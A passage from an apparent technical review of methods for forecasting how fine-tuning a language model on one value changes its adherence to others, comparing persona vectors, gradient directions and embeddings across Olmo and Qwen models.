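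To get usable responses from the pre-trained models, the researchers placed each request in URIAL, a template that presents the text as an exchange with an assistant. They first removed anything value-laden from the template. The choice of layer mattered little. Except at the final layer of the Qwen models, similarities computed at different layers had an average correlation above 0.9 with those at the chosen layer.

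### Gradient directions

Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026) introduced the gradient method in *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* to predict how a dataset would change a model's values. Suppose a model reads a training example and we could change its activation $h$ at one layer without changing the weights. Moving $h$ in the direction of the negative gradient of the loss, $-\partial L/\partial h$, would reduce the loss fastest. Sun and colleagues use this direction to approximate the change that training on the example would encourage.

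Liu and colleagues apply this to the DPO loss, with a response that supports the value as the preferred one, $y_1$, and a response that opposes it as the rejected one, $y_2$. Before training, the model is identical to its frozen reference, so neither response has gained any probability yet. The negative gradient then simplifies to

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y_1\mid x)}{\partial h}-\frac{\partial \log p(y_2\mid x)}{\partial h}\right)$$

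where each derivative uses the activations from its own response. A persona vector captures how the activations differ between the two kinds of response. A gradient direction captures how they would have to move to make the supporting response more likely and the opposing one less likely.

Training changes weights, however, and nobody moves the activations directly. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, show what the shortcut leaves out. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the activation on text $x$ with respect to the weights, and let $\mathbf{v}$ be the direction for some trait. A small training step on $x$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the activation on another text $x'$, measured along $\mathbf{v}$, by about

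$$-\eta\,\mathbf{v}^{\top}J(x')\,J(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h(x)}$$

The gradient method replaces the product $J(x')J(x)^{\top}$ with the identity matrix, which leaves only the projection of the negative gradient onto $\mathbf{v}$. This product plays the same role for activations as $K$ did for the model's raw scores in the earlier formula for a training step, so replacing it assumes that learning carries over evenly from one text to another. The gradient still depends on the model, because we compute it by working backwards through the model's later layers.

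In the original study the gradient method had mixed success. Sun and colleagues averaged the gradients over a whole dataset, projected the average onto a vector for each of 265 values, and ranked the results. They did the same with differences in activations and with text embeddings. Most forecasts beat chance. Activation differences gave the most consistent results, although embeddings did better for SFT. They call their results "somewhat inconclusive". Their value vectors came from sample answers that Claude 4 Opus had written, so off-policy text carried some predictive information here too.

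### How well the forecasts did

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the best activation-based methods reached a Spearman correlation of 0.45 with the measured side effects, while description embeddings reached only 0.05. One likely reason is that a definition mostly reveals what a value is about. For example, the definitions of a value that favours clarifying questions and one that discourages them share a subject and several words, so an embedding model may place them close together, even though responses that follow the two values look quite different.

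A perfect score was never available to any of the five, because cosine similarity is symmetric and the effects of training are not. Take three values with these side effects:

| | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on A** | – | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| **Trained on B** | 0.3 | – | 0.1 |
| **Trained on C** | 0.2 | 0.0 | – |

Suppose a forecaster knows this whole table but must give one number for both directions of each pair. Averaging the two directions gives 0.4 for A and B, 0.3 for A and C, and 0.05 for B and C. These averages have a correlation of 0.84 with the table, and no other symmetric forecast does better. For the real matrices, Liu and colleagues put this ceiling at 0.89. Most of the structure is therefore symmetric, and the asymmetry of training explains only a small part of the gap between 0.45 and 1.

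Noise explains some more of it. If the answers in 339 scenarios were independent choices between two values, an adherence of 0.60 would have a standard error of about 0.03. The standard error of a rise between two models would then be up to about 0.09 on the scale of the side effects, whose average size was 0.18. The real error is probably smaller, because both models are tested on the same scenarios and the judge uses a graded scale. The ceiling of 0.89 does not account for this noise, so the best achievable correlation may be somewhat lower.

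In a pilot study, *may research note* (Liu, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-2 model on nine prohibitions, such as not telling white lies, and measured the 72 side effects among them. Side-effect matrices from different training and test splits correlated at about 0.8. The side effects correlated at about 0.63 with those from training a different model on the same prohibitions, but at only 0.32 with predictions from persona vectors. The eight matrices in the larger experiment correlate with each other at 0.76 on average, so there too, measuring side effects in one model predicts those in another far better than any activation-based method does.

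It is also unclear what the forecast detects. In a short workshop paper, *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels predicted how DPO changed an Olmo model's values, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes. They then found that most of the change came from the model refusing less often, and concluded that their method was probably just detecting this. In their later work they built a new test whose questions and sample answers avoid refusals, but value changes still correlated somewhat with how closely each value was tied to refusing.

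The same could be true of part of the 0.45 correlation. Many of the 66 values concern how willing a model is to help. Some favour answering security questions without suspicion or assisting with legal but risky choices, and others favour caution in unclear situations or extra safeguards for young users. A forecast that only placed each value on a line from permissive to cautious could rank many side effects correctly. Such a forecast would still be useful to a developer, but it would need only one vector rather than 66. Recomputing the correlation after removing the permissive-to-cautious direction from the persona vectors and the measured matrix would show how much correlation remains.

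### What a correlation of 0.45 allows

If the forecasts and the side effects are both roughly normally distributed, a Spearman correlation of 0.45 means that the forecast puts two randomly chosen side effects in the right order about 65% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and forecasts from description embeddings, with a correlation of 0.05, about 52%.

Extreme side effects matter more to a developer than typical ones. Under the same assumption, about 30% of the side effects that the forecast ranks in the worst tenth really belong there, compared with 10% for a random choice. Suppose a developer plans to train a model to give honest feedback on creative work, and wants to know which of the other 65 values this will harm. The seven values with the worst forecasts would include about two of the seven that are harmed most, if the forecast works as well within one row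 of the matrix as it does over the whole matrix. It may not, because part of the 0.45 could come from predicting which values have large side effects in general.

So the forecast is much too weak to certify a dataset as safe. Because it gives only a ranking, a developer who needed to know whether adherence would fall by 2% or 40% would have to train some models first. It also isn't much help in deciding what to test after a run, because running all the tests takes little compute compared with training. It's most useful for making a shortlist of runs when there are too many to try them all.

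### Choosing sets of values

Liu and colleagues tried a use of this kind. They suspected that a model trained on a set of values would retain them more firmly if the values were similar to one another. They defined the coherence of a set as the average cosine similarity over all pairs of its values (15 pairs for six values). Unlike in the main forecasts, they took the persona vectors from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen-3-8B.

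They drew 100,000 random sets of six from the 49 values, divided the range of coherence into four equal bands, and picked 16 sets from each. They then trained Qwen-3-8B by DPO on each of the 64 sets, using 2,000 pairs per value.

To test robustness, the researchers gave each trained model 300 scenarios in which a value from its set conflicted with one from outside the set. They then repeated each scenario after inserting an answer that violated the trained value, as though the model had given it, and a user message asking to hear more. A robust model returns to its trained value instead of continuing in the direction of the inserted answer. The score is the share of scenarios where the model still follows its set, out of those where it did so originally. This corrects for some models having learned their values better than others.

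The correlation between coherence and robustness was 0.43. With 64 sets, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.6, so the relationship is probably real but its strength is uncertain. Two other measures of robustness, adapted from earlier papers, gave correlations of 0.58 and 0.62. When coherence was computed from description embeddings, the three correlations were 0.12, 0.14 and 0.10, and none was statistically significant.

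The way the researchers picked the sets favors the persona vectors. They sampled evenly from four bands of persona-vector coherence, which includes many more extreme sets than chance would, and a wider range usually raises a correlation. The correlation would probably be lower among ordinary random sets. The comparison with descriptions is also uneven, because the researchers did not spread the sets out by description coherence. Spreading a second group of sets that way would make the comparison fair.

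## Pre-trained, instruction-tuned and mixed sources compared

The main forecasts all came from pre-trained models reading their own text. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues changed the source. They took their two smaller models, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen-3-8B, and computed persona vectors and gradient directions for each in three ways:

- The pre-trained model wrote the elicitation text and supplied the activations, as in the main experiment.
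- The value-neutral SFT model wrote the text and supplied the activations. This is the instruction-tuned version from which the DPO runs started.
- The SFT model wrote the text, and the pre-trained model read it and supplied the activations.

They compared each set of forecasts with the side effects of the SFT runs, which had started from the pre-trained models. Activations from the pre-trained model on its own text gave the best forecasts on average. They had expected the SFT model to help, since a model that follows instructions better should write clearer examples of each value. They concluded that on-policy activations are important.

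In the earlier notation, where $Q(w,r)$ is the quality of the forecast with writer $w$ and reader $r$, and P and I are the pre-trained and SFT models, the result is

$$Q(P,P)>Q(I,I)\qquad\text{and}\qquad Q(P,P)>Q(I,P)$$

This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it is compatible with several explanations.

### How a pre-trained model writes usable answers

A pre-trained model given only a question may repeat it, invent more questions or add background instead of answering. The URIAL template avoids this by showing the model example answers. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, built it from a system prompt and three example exchanges, which total 1,011 tokens and are the same for every question. The example answers typically restate the question, list numbered points and end with a friendly summary, and the model answers the next question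 in the same style.

The system prompt in the original URIAL template comes from Llama-2-chat and instructs the model to be honest, polite and harmless. In one of the template's examples, a user asks how best to torture a friend who stole some money, and the answer offers sympathy, ethical warnings and constructive suggestions. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama-2-7B scored 1.57 for safety with a plain template and 4.29 with URIAL. A thousand tokens of context can therefore change behaviour a lot, which is probably why Liu and colleagues wrote a neutral version. Their template may also have contributed to their result, because they used it for the pre-trained models, while the SFT models presumably answered in an ordinary chat format.

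Other results from Lin and colleagues make the failed guess less surprising. Averaged over six qualities such as helpfulness and clarity, Llama-2-7B scored 4.33 with URIAL, close to the 4.47 of its chat version. Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, higher than the 4.44 of its official SFT version. A pre-trained model with good examples in its context can therefore write about as well as a fine-tuned one. The value-neutral SFT model also had fairly light training, and about half of its examples were maths or code, which would do little to improve its writing of things like tactless feedback on a poem.

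These scores don't show which model wrote better elicitation text. Lin and colleagues didn't ask their models to violate a value on purpose, and a neutral template gives the model less guidance than the original.

### What each comparison isolates

The on-policy conclusion depends on comparing $Q(P,P)$ with $Q(I,P)$. The pre-trained model processes the responses in both cases, so only the text differs. The two sets of responses come from different models, but any other difference between them could also affect the comparison.

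$Q(P,P)$ and $Q(I,I)$ are both on-policy, so something else must explain the gap between them. The pre-trained model might do better because the SFT runs started from it, or because its text gives better predictions whichever model processes it.

Both models also read the SFT model's text, so $Q(I,I)$ and $Q(I,P)$ can be compared with the text held fixed. The two main explanations predict different results. The SFT model should give the better forecast if what matters is that a model reads its own text, whereas the pre-trained model should if what matters is that the reader is the starting model. Liu and colleagues report that both conditions do worse than the pre-trained model on its own text, but they don't rank the two in their summary.

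The table gives the condition that should forecast better if only one factor were at work.

| The factor that matters | $Q(P,P)$ or $Q(I,P)$ | $Q(P,P)$ or $Q(I,I)$ | $Q(I,I)$ or $Q(I,P)$ | $Q(P,I)$ or $Q(I,I)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reader wrote the text | $Q(P,P)$ | equal | $Q(I,I)$ | $Q(I,I)$ |
| The reader is the starting model | $Q(P,P)$ and $Q(I,P)$ equal | $Q(P,P)$ | $Q(I,P)$ | equal |
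| The pre-trained model's text is better | $Q(P,P)$ | $Q(P,P)$ | equal | $Q(P,I)$ |

The better-text explanation predicts both reported results by itself. The on-policy explanation predicts only that $Q(P,P)$ beats $Q(I,P)$, and the starting-model explanation predicts only that $Q(P,P)$ beats $Q(I,I)$. These last two explanations could both be true, and together they would account for both results, but the results don't require either.

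The missing condition is $Q(P,I)$, in which the SFT model reads the pre-trained model's text. The earlier test of whether matching helps then becomes

$$Q(P,I)<Q(P,P)+Q(I,I)-Q(I,P)$$

With hypothetical correlations of 0.50 for $Q(P,P)$, 0.44 for $Q(I,I)$ and 0.46 for $Q(I,P)$, the threshold is 0.48. If the SFT model reached only 0.40 on the pre-trained model's text, each model would do best on its own writing, and the on-policy conclusion would hold. If it reached 0.49, the pre-trained model's text would be better for both models, and there would be no benefit from matching. The three conditions that Liu and colleagues tested would give the same results in either case.

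Filling the gap would take little compute because both models and both sets of text already exist. The SFT model would have to read at most about 132,000 short responses (1,000 on each side for each of 66 values).

### Foreign text or weaker text?

The SFT model's responses may not differ much from what the pre-trained model would write. Lin and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 instructions, then checked how the pre-trained Llama-2-7B ranked the chat model's chosen token at every position. That token ranked first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. Across three pairs of models, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. These were mostly stylistic words, such as "However" and "Here", or parts of refusals and safety disclaimers. The models' predictions differed most near the start of an answer.

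A persona vector averages over all the tokens in a response, so a few surprising ones should have limited influence. Much of the foreignness should also cancel, as in the toy example, because the SFT model wrote both sets of responses. There is also a lack of evidence that pre-trained models detect foreign text. Foreignness is therefore an unlikely reason for $Q(I,P)$ to fall below $Q(P,P)$.

The two models could still write very different answers. Lin and colleagues gave the pre-trained model the chat model's answer up to each position and checked only its prediction for the next token. If the chat model opens with "However" where the pre-trained model would have answered directly, the rest of the answer may differ completely, even though each later token is likely given the ones before it. So the SFT model's text can be predictable token by token and still be a weaker example of the value.

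One possible reason is that the SFT model is more reluctant to write the opposing responses. In *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Sun and colleagues tracked the values of Olmo-3-7B through its official training. The pre-trained model complied with harmful requests, as expected of a model that only continues text, and SFT made it noticeably safer. A pre-trained model told to flatter, lecture or mislead may comply, while an SFT model may soften the answer or add a caveat, which would shrink the difference between the two sets of responses.

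Liu and colleagues' SFT model had different, value-neutral training. However, about 12% of its examples came from collections built to teach safe behaviour or appropriate refusal. Most examples from those collections failed the neutrality check, so the ones that passed are probably mild, and any softening may be slight. Comparing the judge's scores on the two sets of responses would show whether there was any.

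The judge could also create a difference between models by rejecting more of one model's responses, but Moskvoretskii and colleagues found some evidence that a low pass rate does little harm. They extracted persona vectors from many checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B's pre-training, keeping responses that scored at least 50 for the trait. Vectors from checkpoints where few responses passed could steer as strongly as those from later checkpoints. However, this result concerns steering and doesn't test the cosines that a forecast uses.

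They also found that different ways of eliciting a trait brought out different facets of it, though every method gave a working vector. One method described a character called Alex who acts with intent to cause harm, then asked what Alex would do with a neighbour's wallet. This finding is more worrying for the comparison, because the pre-trained model's text under URIAL and the SFT model's text under a chat prompt might likewise express different kinds of frankness. The kind closer to what the SFT runs taught, or to what the scenarios tested, would then give better predictions, regardless of which model processed the text.

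In the pilot study, the *may research note*, persona vectors predicted side effects better when the questions set the target value against another value than when a language model wrote ordinary questions about the target. The writer and the reader were the same in both cases. According to the note, the side effects were measured on scenarios that also set values against each other, so the gain may partly reflect similarity between the questions and the test.

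A cleaner version of the three-way comparison would match the two sets of responses and also hold constant what comes before each response when the model reading it processes it. If one set followed a thousand tokens of URIAL and the other followed a chat prompt, the activations would differ even if the responses were identical.

### How firm is the ordering?

The average covers only four combinations of two models and two methods, and the ordering may not hold in each. Liu and colleagues report whether their comparison with real training pairs was statistically significant, but not whether this one was. With three conditions, any given one would come first by chance about a third of the time.

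Testing the two models is also close to running the same test twice. Their SFT side-effect matrices have a Spearman correlation of 0.90, and both tests use the same values, training examples, scenarios and judge. An error in any of these could bias both results in the same direction.

The precision of each forecast's score is hard to estimate. If the more than 3,000 side effects were independent, the standard error of a Spearman correlation would be about 0.02. But each value appears in dozens of cells of the matrix, and if the effective sample size were closer to 66, the number of values, the standard error would be about 0.12. The gap between two forecasts' scores is less noisy than either score because both forecasts are ranked against the same matrix. One could estimate the gap's uncertainty by resampling whole values, recomputing both correlations each time and counting how often their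 order reverses.

The result contradicted the researchers' own guess, so they are unlikely to have adjusted the analysis to get it. However, they offered their explanation after seeing the data and may have shaped it to fit.

The evidence here does not cover the larger models, and size could matter because the difference between how instruction-tuned models process their own text and other models' text grows with size. The missing condition is the SFT model reading text it did not generate, and at 7 or 8 billion parameters even that might show only a small effect.

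### A test on the DPO runs

The comparison used only the SFT runs. The DPO runs start from a different model, the value-neutral SFT model. If the starting model's activations predict best, the order of $Q(P,P)$ and $Q(I,I)$ should reverse when the same vectors are used to predict the effects of DPO. If $Q(P,P)$ did better only because the pre-trained model generated better text, it should again predict better. If it matters only that a model processes its own text, the two should predict equally well on both kinds of run.

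This test also needs no new training. Liu and colleagues have already measured the DPO side effects, and for their work on grouping values they computed persona vectors and gradient directions for all 66 values from the SFT versions of both smaller models. The remaining steps are to correlate the cosines between those vectors with the DPO matrices and compare the result with the pre-trained models' score.

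A weaker form of the starting-model claim allows for the pre-trained model's text being better as well. It predicts only that the SFT model gains ground on the DPO runs:

$$Q_{\text{DPO}}(I,I)-Q_{\text{DPO}}(P,P)>Q_{\text{SFT}}(I,I)-Q_{\text{SFT}}(P,P)$$

where the subscript is the training method whose effects the vectors have to predict. If one model's text is better by the same amount on both kinds of run, that advantage cancels.

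Such a shift is possible. For the same model, the SFT and DPO matrices correlate at only 0.60 to 0.69, while matrices from different models trained by the same method correlate at 0.87 to 0.94. So something about the method changes the pattern of side effects much more than the choice of model does. It could be the starting model, but SFT and DPO also used different data and different losses.

One could test whether the starting model's activations matter by comparing two differences for each pair of values: the DPO side effect minus the SFT side effect, and the SFT model's cosine minus the pre-trained model's cosine. If the starting model's activations matter, pairs whose cosine rises during instruction tuning should tend to have a larger side effect under DPO than under SFT. The subtraction would remove whatever the two matrices share, including any general tendency for permissive values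 to rise together.

Even a clear reversal wouldn't be conclusive, because the SFT model's text might resemble the DPO data more. The cleanest experiment would repeat the SFT runs from the value-neutral SFT models with the same 5,000 examples per value, so that only the starting model differed. With 66 values and two models, this would take 132 short runs of roughly 313 updates each.

In Liu's pilot study (*may research note*), the DPO runs started from an SFT version of Olmo-2-7B, and the persona vectors came from that model reading its own text. According to the starting-model claim, these vectors should best predict the effects of fine-tuning, but the study has no vectors from the pre-trained Olmo-2 to compare them with.

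### Real training pairs as elicitation text

The other comparison in the appendix, described earlier, also replaces text the model wrote with text it didn't, in this case the actual DPO training pairs. Using these pairs gave persona vectors a small, non-significant improvement and made gradient directions significantly worse. Liu and colleagues had treated the pairs as an oracle, an upper limit that a developer might reach by knowing exactly what data the model would see.

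The result for persona vectors fits poorly with the on-policy explanation. The training pairs come from public datasets, so they should differ from these models' own outputs at least as much as answers from a model's own SFT version do. If that difference were what lowered $Q(I,P)$, the training pairs should have done at least as much harm, but they did none that was detectable. The best reply is that the training pairs also contain whatever DPO taught, and this advantage could have hidden the harm. A non-significant gain is compatible with that reply, but also with there being no harm at all.

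Liu and colleagues' explanation is that elicitation text has sharper contrast, which is plausible given how they selected the training pairs. Their relevance threshold measures the judge's confidence about which response is better, and that confidence can be very high even when the difference is tiny.

In the sample pair that illustrates the labelling, a user asks whether Darwin or Shakespeare is a music artist. Both responses say that neither is and describe the two men's work in similar terms, but one adds that Shakespeare's works often involve music. That sentence is nearly the only difference between the responses that is relevant to the value of giving accurate overall impressions. Under the elicitation recipe, one prompt would have demanded an accurate impression and the other a misleading one.

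Low contrast makes a vector noisier, but by the earlier formula for noise, four times as many responses make up for half the contrast. There were 4,000 training pairs and at most 1,000 elicitation responses per side, so the training pairs could have half the contrast and still give an equally precise vector. In *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Sun and colleagues also report that their forecasts from training data hardly changed when they used only 1% of each dataset. So random noise probably isn't the main problem.

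Systematic differences are a better candidate, because averaging doesn't remove them. If preferred responses tend to be longer or more polite for every value, every vector will include that unwanted difference. Many pairs were also relevant to several values before each pair was assigned to one, so the vector for frankness may contain some of the vector for brevity. This second kind of overlap is partly useful for forecasting, because a model trained on those pairs will also learn some brevity.

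Contrast alone doesn't explain why the two methods reacted so differently, since weaker contrast should hurt both. The gradient method does have a particular weakness with unfamiliar text. If the model gives a token probability $p$, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z}=1-p$$

where $z$ is the model's raw score for that token. Tokens that the model expects contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and surprising ones contribute a lot. Suppose a model gives 93% of a response's tokens a probability of 0.9, and the other 7% a probability of 0.05. The surprising tokens then supply

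$$\frac{0.07\times0.95}{0.07\times0.95+0.93\times0.1}\approx 42\%$$

of the total. In a persona vector, which weights all tokens equally, they would supply 7%. At a middle layer the later layers rescale these contributions, so the figures are only illustrative. But if text from other writers surprises a model mainly in its style, gradient directions will contain much more of that style than persona vectors do.

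Style common to both responses in a preference pair would largely cancel, but the two responses often come from different models, and then their stylistic differences remain. This is the strongest argument for the on-policy explanation in the DPO comparison, and it applies much more to gradient directions than to persona vectors.

Sun and colleagues found a different problem with preference pairs. They trained an Olmo SFT model by DPO on a dataset where the preferred responses were safer than the rejected ones, but the model became less safe because even the preferred responses were far less safe than what it would have written unprompted. The difference between the paired responses therefore pointed in the opposite direction to the model's actual change. That dataset belongs to the HH-RLHF collection, which supplied 18% of the pairs in Liu and colleagues' DPO runs. Elicitation text probably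 avoids the problem, because a model's natural answer should usually lie between its answers under two opposed prompts. Again, however, the problem should harm both persona vectors and gradient directions.

The existing comparison changes authorship and contrast at the same time, because the model itself wrote the high-contrast elicitation text and others wrote the low-contrast training pairs. Two new datasets could separate these factors. For the first, a second model could answer the elicitation prompts, which would give high-contrast text written by another model. For the second, a researcher could pair the model's own responses that the judge scored only slightly apart, which would give low-contrast text written by the model itself. If gradient directions fail on the first set and work on the second, the cause is that the text was written by others. The reverse pattern would support Liu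 and colleagues' explanation, and would mean that developers using gradients should look for text that clearly expresses both sides of a value, even if another model wrote it.

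## How far one model's representations stand in for another's

The three-way comparison involved only a pre-trained model and its own SFT version. A developer might also want to use activations from an unrelated model, such as a smaller one that is easier to run. Liu and colleagues don't report the direct test, which would use persona vectors from one model to forecast the side effects measured in another. But they compare models in several other ways, and the results suggest that using an unrelated model's activations would reduce accuracy only slightly.

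### Do models arrange values alike?

A persona-vector forecast uses only the cosines between vectors, so two models with the same cosines give the same forecast. Liu and colleagues computed the cosines among all 66 values for each combination of four models and two training methods. The eight matrices are similar, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.84 and a minimum of 0.75.

Liu and colleagues label the matrices "SFT" or "DPO" without stating which model supplied the vectors for each. The vectors most likely came from the starting model of those runs, which is the pre-trained model for "SFT" and the value-neutral SFT model for "DPO". This would fit their other experiments, where they also take persona vectors from value-neutral SFT models. The pre-trained model can't have supplied the vectors both times, because the two matrices for one model would then be identical, and they correlate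 at only 0.82 to 0.89. The source also can't be a model that has been through DPO, since there are 49 of those for each starting point.

The same reading probably applies to the main forecasts. The method description mentions only pre-trained models, but according to the results caption, the vectors come from the model being trained, which for DPO would be the value-neutral SFT model. If so, the DPO runs already have a forecast from their own starting model, and nobody has yet scored the pre-trained model's vectors against them.

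On this reading, the agreement between cosines looks like this:

| Vectors compared | 7–8B models | 30–32B models |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo and Qwen, both value-neutral SFT | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Olmo and Qwen, both pre-trained | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Olmo, pre-trained and value-neutral SFT | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Qwen, pre-trained and value-neutral SFT | 0.83 | 0.88 |

In the smaller models, switching to another family changed the cosines less than switching to another training stage of the same family. The prompts could explain this, if the pre-trained models all wrote their responses under the URIAL template and the SFT models under a chat format. In the larger models, however, switching training stage changed the cosines no more than switching family did.

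An agreement of 0.90 is high. Switching to a different model changes the cosines about as much as switching to a different layer of the same model. But some of the agreement must come from the shared method, because every model answered under prompts that the same Gemini model had written for each value.

How much accuracy would a borrowed set of cosines lose? Let $r$ be the correlation between a model's own cosines and its side effects, and $q$ the correlation between its cosines and another model's. The borrowed cosines must then correlate with the side effects somewhere in the range

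$$qr\pm\sqrt{(1-q^2)(1-r^2)}$$

With $r=0.45$ and $q=0.84$, the borrowed forecast could score anywhere from −0.11 to 0.86, so high agreement alone guarantees very little. Two simple assumptions narrow the range. If the other model's cosines are informative only through what they share with the first model's, the borrowed forecast scores $qr\approx0.38$. If both sets are equally noisy measurements of one common arrangement, it scores 0.45, the same as a forecast from the first model's own cosines. The actual score seems likely to fall between these figures. Liu and colleagues could check this with matrices they already have, without any new training.

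An overall correlation can also hide differences in detail. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged each model's activations for each role. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the roles vary most. The first direction runs from fantastical characters to assistant-like ones, and the roles' positions along it correlated above 0.92 for every pair of models. On the second, Qwen and Llama correlated at 0.89, but Gemma's correlation with either was below 0.61. On the third, Qwen and Llama correlated at 0.56, and Gemma's direction was nearly unrelated to theirs.

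If values behave like roles, a forecast based on another model's representations would capture the broadest contrast, perhaps the one between permissive and cautious values. It would do worse on finer distinctions, which matter to a developer choosing between two similar values.

### Similar angles, different coordinates

Because a model's coordinates are arbitrary, two models can have the same cosines between their vectors even when one model's vectors are useless in the other. Suppose model A represents frankness as $(1,0)$ and brevity as $(0.8,0.6)$, while model B represents them as $(0,1)$ and $(-0.6,0.8)$. The cosine between frankness and brevity is 0.8 in both models, so the forecasts are identical. But A's frankness vector is at right angles to B's, and its cosine with B's brevity vector is −0.6. Adding it to B's activations would leave frankness unchanged and reduce brevity.

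In this example a quarter turn converts A's vectors into B's. For real models a researcher has to estimate the turn from matched data. Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be the two models' activations for the same items, with the average subtracted. The orthogonal Procrustes method finds the rotation (or reflection) that brings them closest together:

$$\min_R\;\lVert XR-Y\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad R^{\top}R=I$$

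If $X^{\top}Y$ has the singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, the answer is $R=UV^{\top}$.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares models that each learned a single language. An item's nearest neighbour in another model's space was the correct match 0.2% of the time without any adjustment and 88.7% of the time after one rotation. More flexible maps brought the activations closer together but produced fewer correct matches. A rotation preserves every angle, while the flexible maps can stretch some directions more than others, so much of what the models have in common seems to be in the angles.

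Researchers who steer one model with another's vectors therefore first fit a map between the two models' representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation with Procrustes on one set of concepts and tests it on others. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), vectors mapped by a rotation had much of the effect of vectors computed in the steered model itself.

A pre-trained model and its instruction-tuned descendant are a special case, since fine-tuning may leave the coordinates mostly unchanged. Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis after running the pre-trained version of Gemma 2 27B on role-playing responses written by the instruction-tuned version. Without any rotation, the first three directions had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the originals. This is the same kind of comparison as $Q(I,I)$ with $Q(I,P)$, on different material, because the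 text stays fixed and only the model processing it changes.

Lu and colleagues also report cosines above 0.99 between the two versions' vectors for the same role, but this is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. A role vector here is a mean activation and, unlike a persona vector, has no opposite subtracted from it. If all roles share a component of length 10 and each has its own component of length 1, two roles whose own components are orthogonal would have a cosine of $100/101\approx0.99$. The cosines between the main directions are better evidence because Lu and colleagues subtracted the average role before computing them.

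The Gemma result suggests that it matters fairly little whether an instruction-tuned model or its ancestor processes the text. If the same holds for values in Olmo and Qwen, most of the gap between the pre-trained and SFT sources in Liu and colleagues' comparison would come from the text. The Gemma result therefore gives some support to the better-text explanation, but it concerns roles rather than values and covers only one model.

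### Borrowing measured side effects

Instead of another model's activations, a developer could borrow the side effects that somebody has already measured in it. Averaging Liu and colleagues' correlations by what differs between the two sides gives:

| What differs | Agreement of persona-vector cosines | Agreement of measured side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Only the training method | 0.86 | 0.65 |
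| Both | 0.81 | 0.65 |

A different training method means only a different starting model for the cosines, but it also means different data and a different loss for the side effects.

As in the pilot study, another model's side effects predict far better than a model's own activations do (0.91 against 0.45). Even side effects from another model trained by the other method predict better, at 0.65. When the method differs, side effects measured in the same model predict no better than those measured in a different one.

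The table is also some evidence against the claim that the starting model's activations matter most. If the starting model's arrangement of values caused much of the difference between SFT and DPO side effects, we would expect the arrangements to differ a lot too, but they hardly do. The data and the loss are more likely causes. The small changes in the cosines could still be the ones that matter, and the test on differences proposed earlier would show whether they are.

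Noise can't explain much of the gap between 0.45 and the ceiling either. If two equally noisy matrices correlate at 0.91, at least 91% of the variation in each is signal, and a perfect forecast would correlate with either at $\sqrt{0.91}\approx0.95$ or more. This assumes independent errors, but every model faced the same scenarios and the same judge, so some errors are shared and the true figure is probably lower.

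The comparison with activations isn't entirely fair, because another model's side effects include any shift that every run produces, such as the one from learning to act as an assistant. A cosine between two values captures that shift only by chance. Subtracting each tested value's average across runs from all the matrices would show how well another model's side effects predict what changes when a model is trained on one value rather than another.

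The main drawback is the compute needed to train and test the other model on the same data and by the same method. This is worthwhile when the other model is much smaller. The side effects in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo correlate with those in the 32-billion one at 0.93 for DPO and 0.91 for SFT, and each run of the smaller model takes roughly a fifth of the compute. With Qwen, using the 8-billion-parameter model in place of the 30-billion one would save no compute, because the larger model uses only about 3 billion parameters per token.

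Prompting takes even less compute. In the pilot study, *may research note*, Liu gave each copy of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo-2 a system prompt that pointed towards one prohibition, and measured how adherence to the other prohibitions changed. The changes correlated significantly with the effects of actual DPO. The method needs no training and uses the developer's own model, but it draws on behaviour instead of activations. It also depends on the model responding to prompts, and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct responded so weakly that Liu couldn't reliably extract persona vectors from it.

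One model's representations stand in for another's much less well when the training data differs too. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each made up of a pre-trained model and a version its developers had trained further. They gave each model the same forced-choice question under two prompts that differed in one attribute of the person it should answer as, such as tolerance for risk. They measured the attribute's effect as the change in the log odds between the two answers.

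The measure used to score predictions of these effects is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a prediction of no effect. Predictions made by multiplying all the effects in a model's own pre-trained version by one fitted number scored 0.62 to 0.79. Predictions made by transferring effects directly from another model had a median score of 0.47.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether training changes the effects in the same way across models. For each attribute and type of question, they estimated how much training had amplified the effect in one model, then applied those multipliers to another model, with a single adjustment for overall strength. The transferred multipliers did worse than one uniform multiplier in 40 of 42 cases, and significantly worse in 29. A more flexible version avoided these losses but gave no significant gain.

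These results are compatible with the high agreement that Liu and colleagues found between different models' side effects. They trained every model on the same examples, whereas Zhou and colleagues compared models that different developers had trained on different data. Multipliers borrowed between Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct had no significant advantage over a uniform one, even though the two share a pre-trained model. The effect of a particular dataset seems to be what carries over from model to model.

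Zhou and colleagues give another reason to be careful with high correlations. When they reworded the prompts, the multipliers before and after correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 without subtracting the average first, but at only 0.15 to 0.63 after subtracting it. Liu and colleagues' figures don't have exactly this problem because Spearman correlation removes the overall average, but it doesn't remove the average for each tested value.

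### A taxonomy from one model, tested on others

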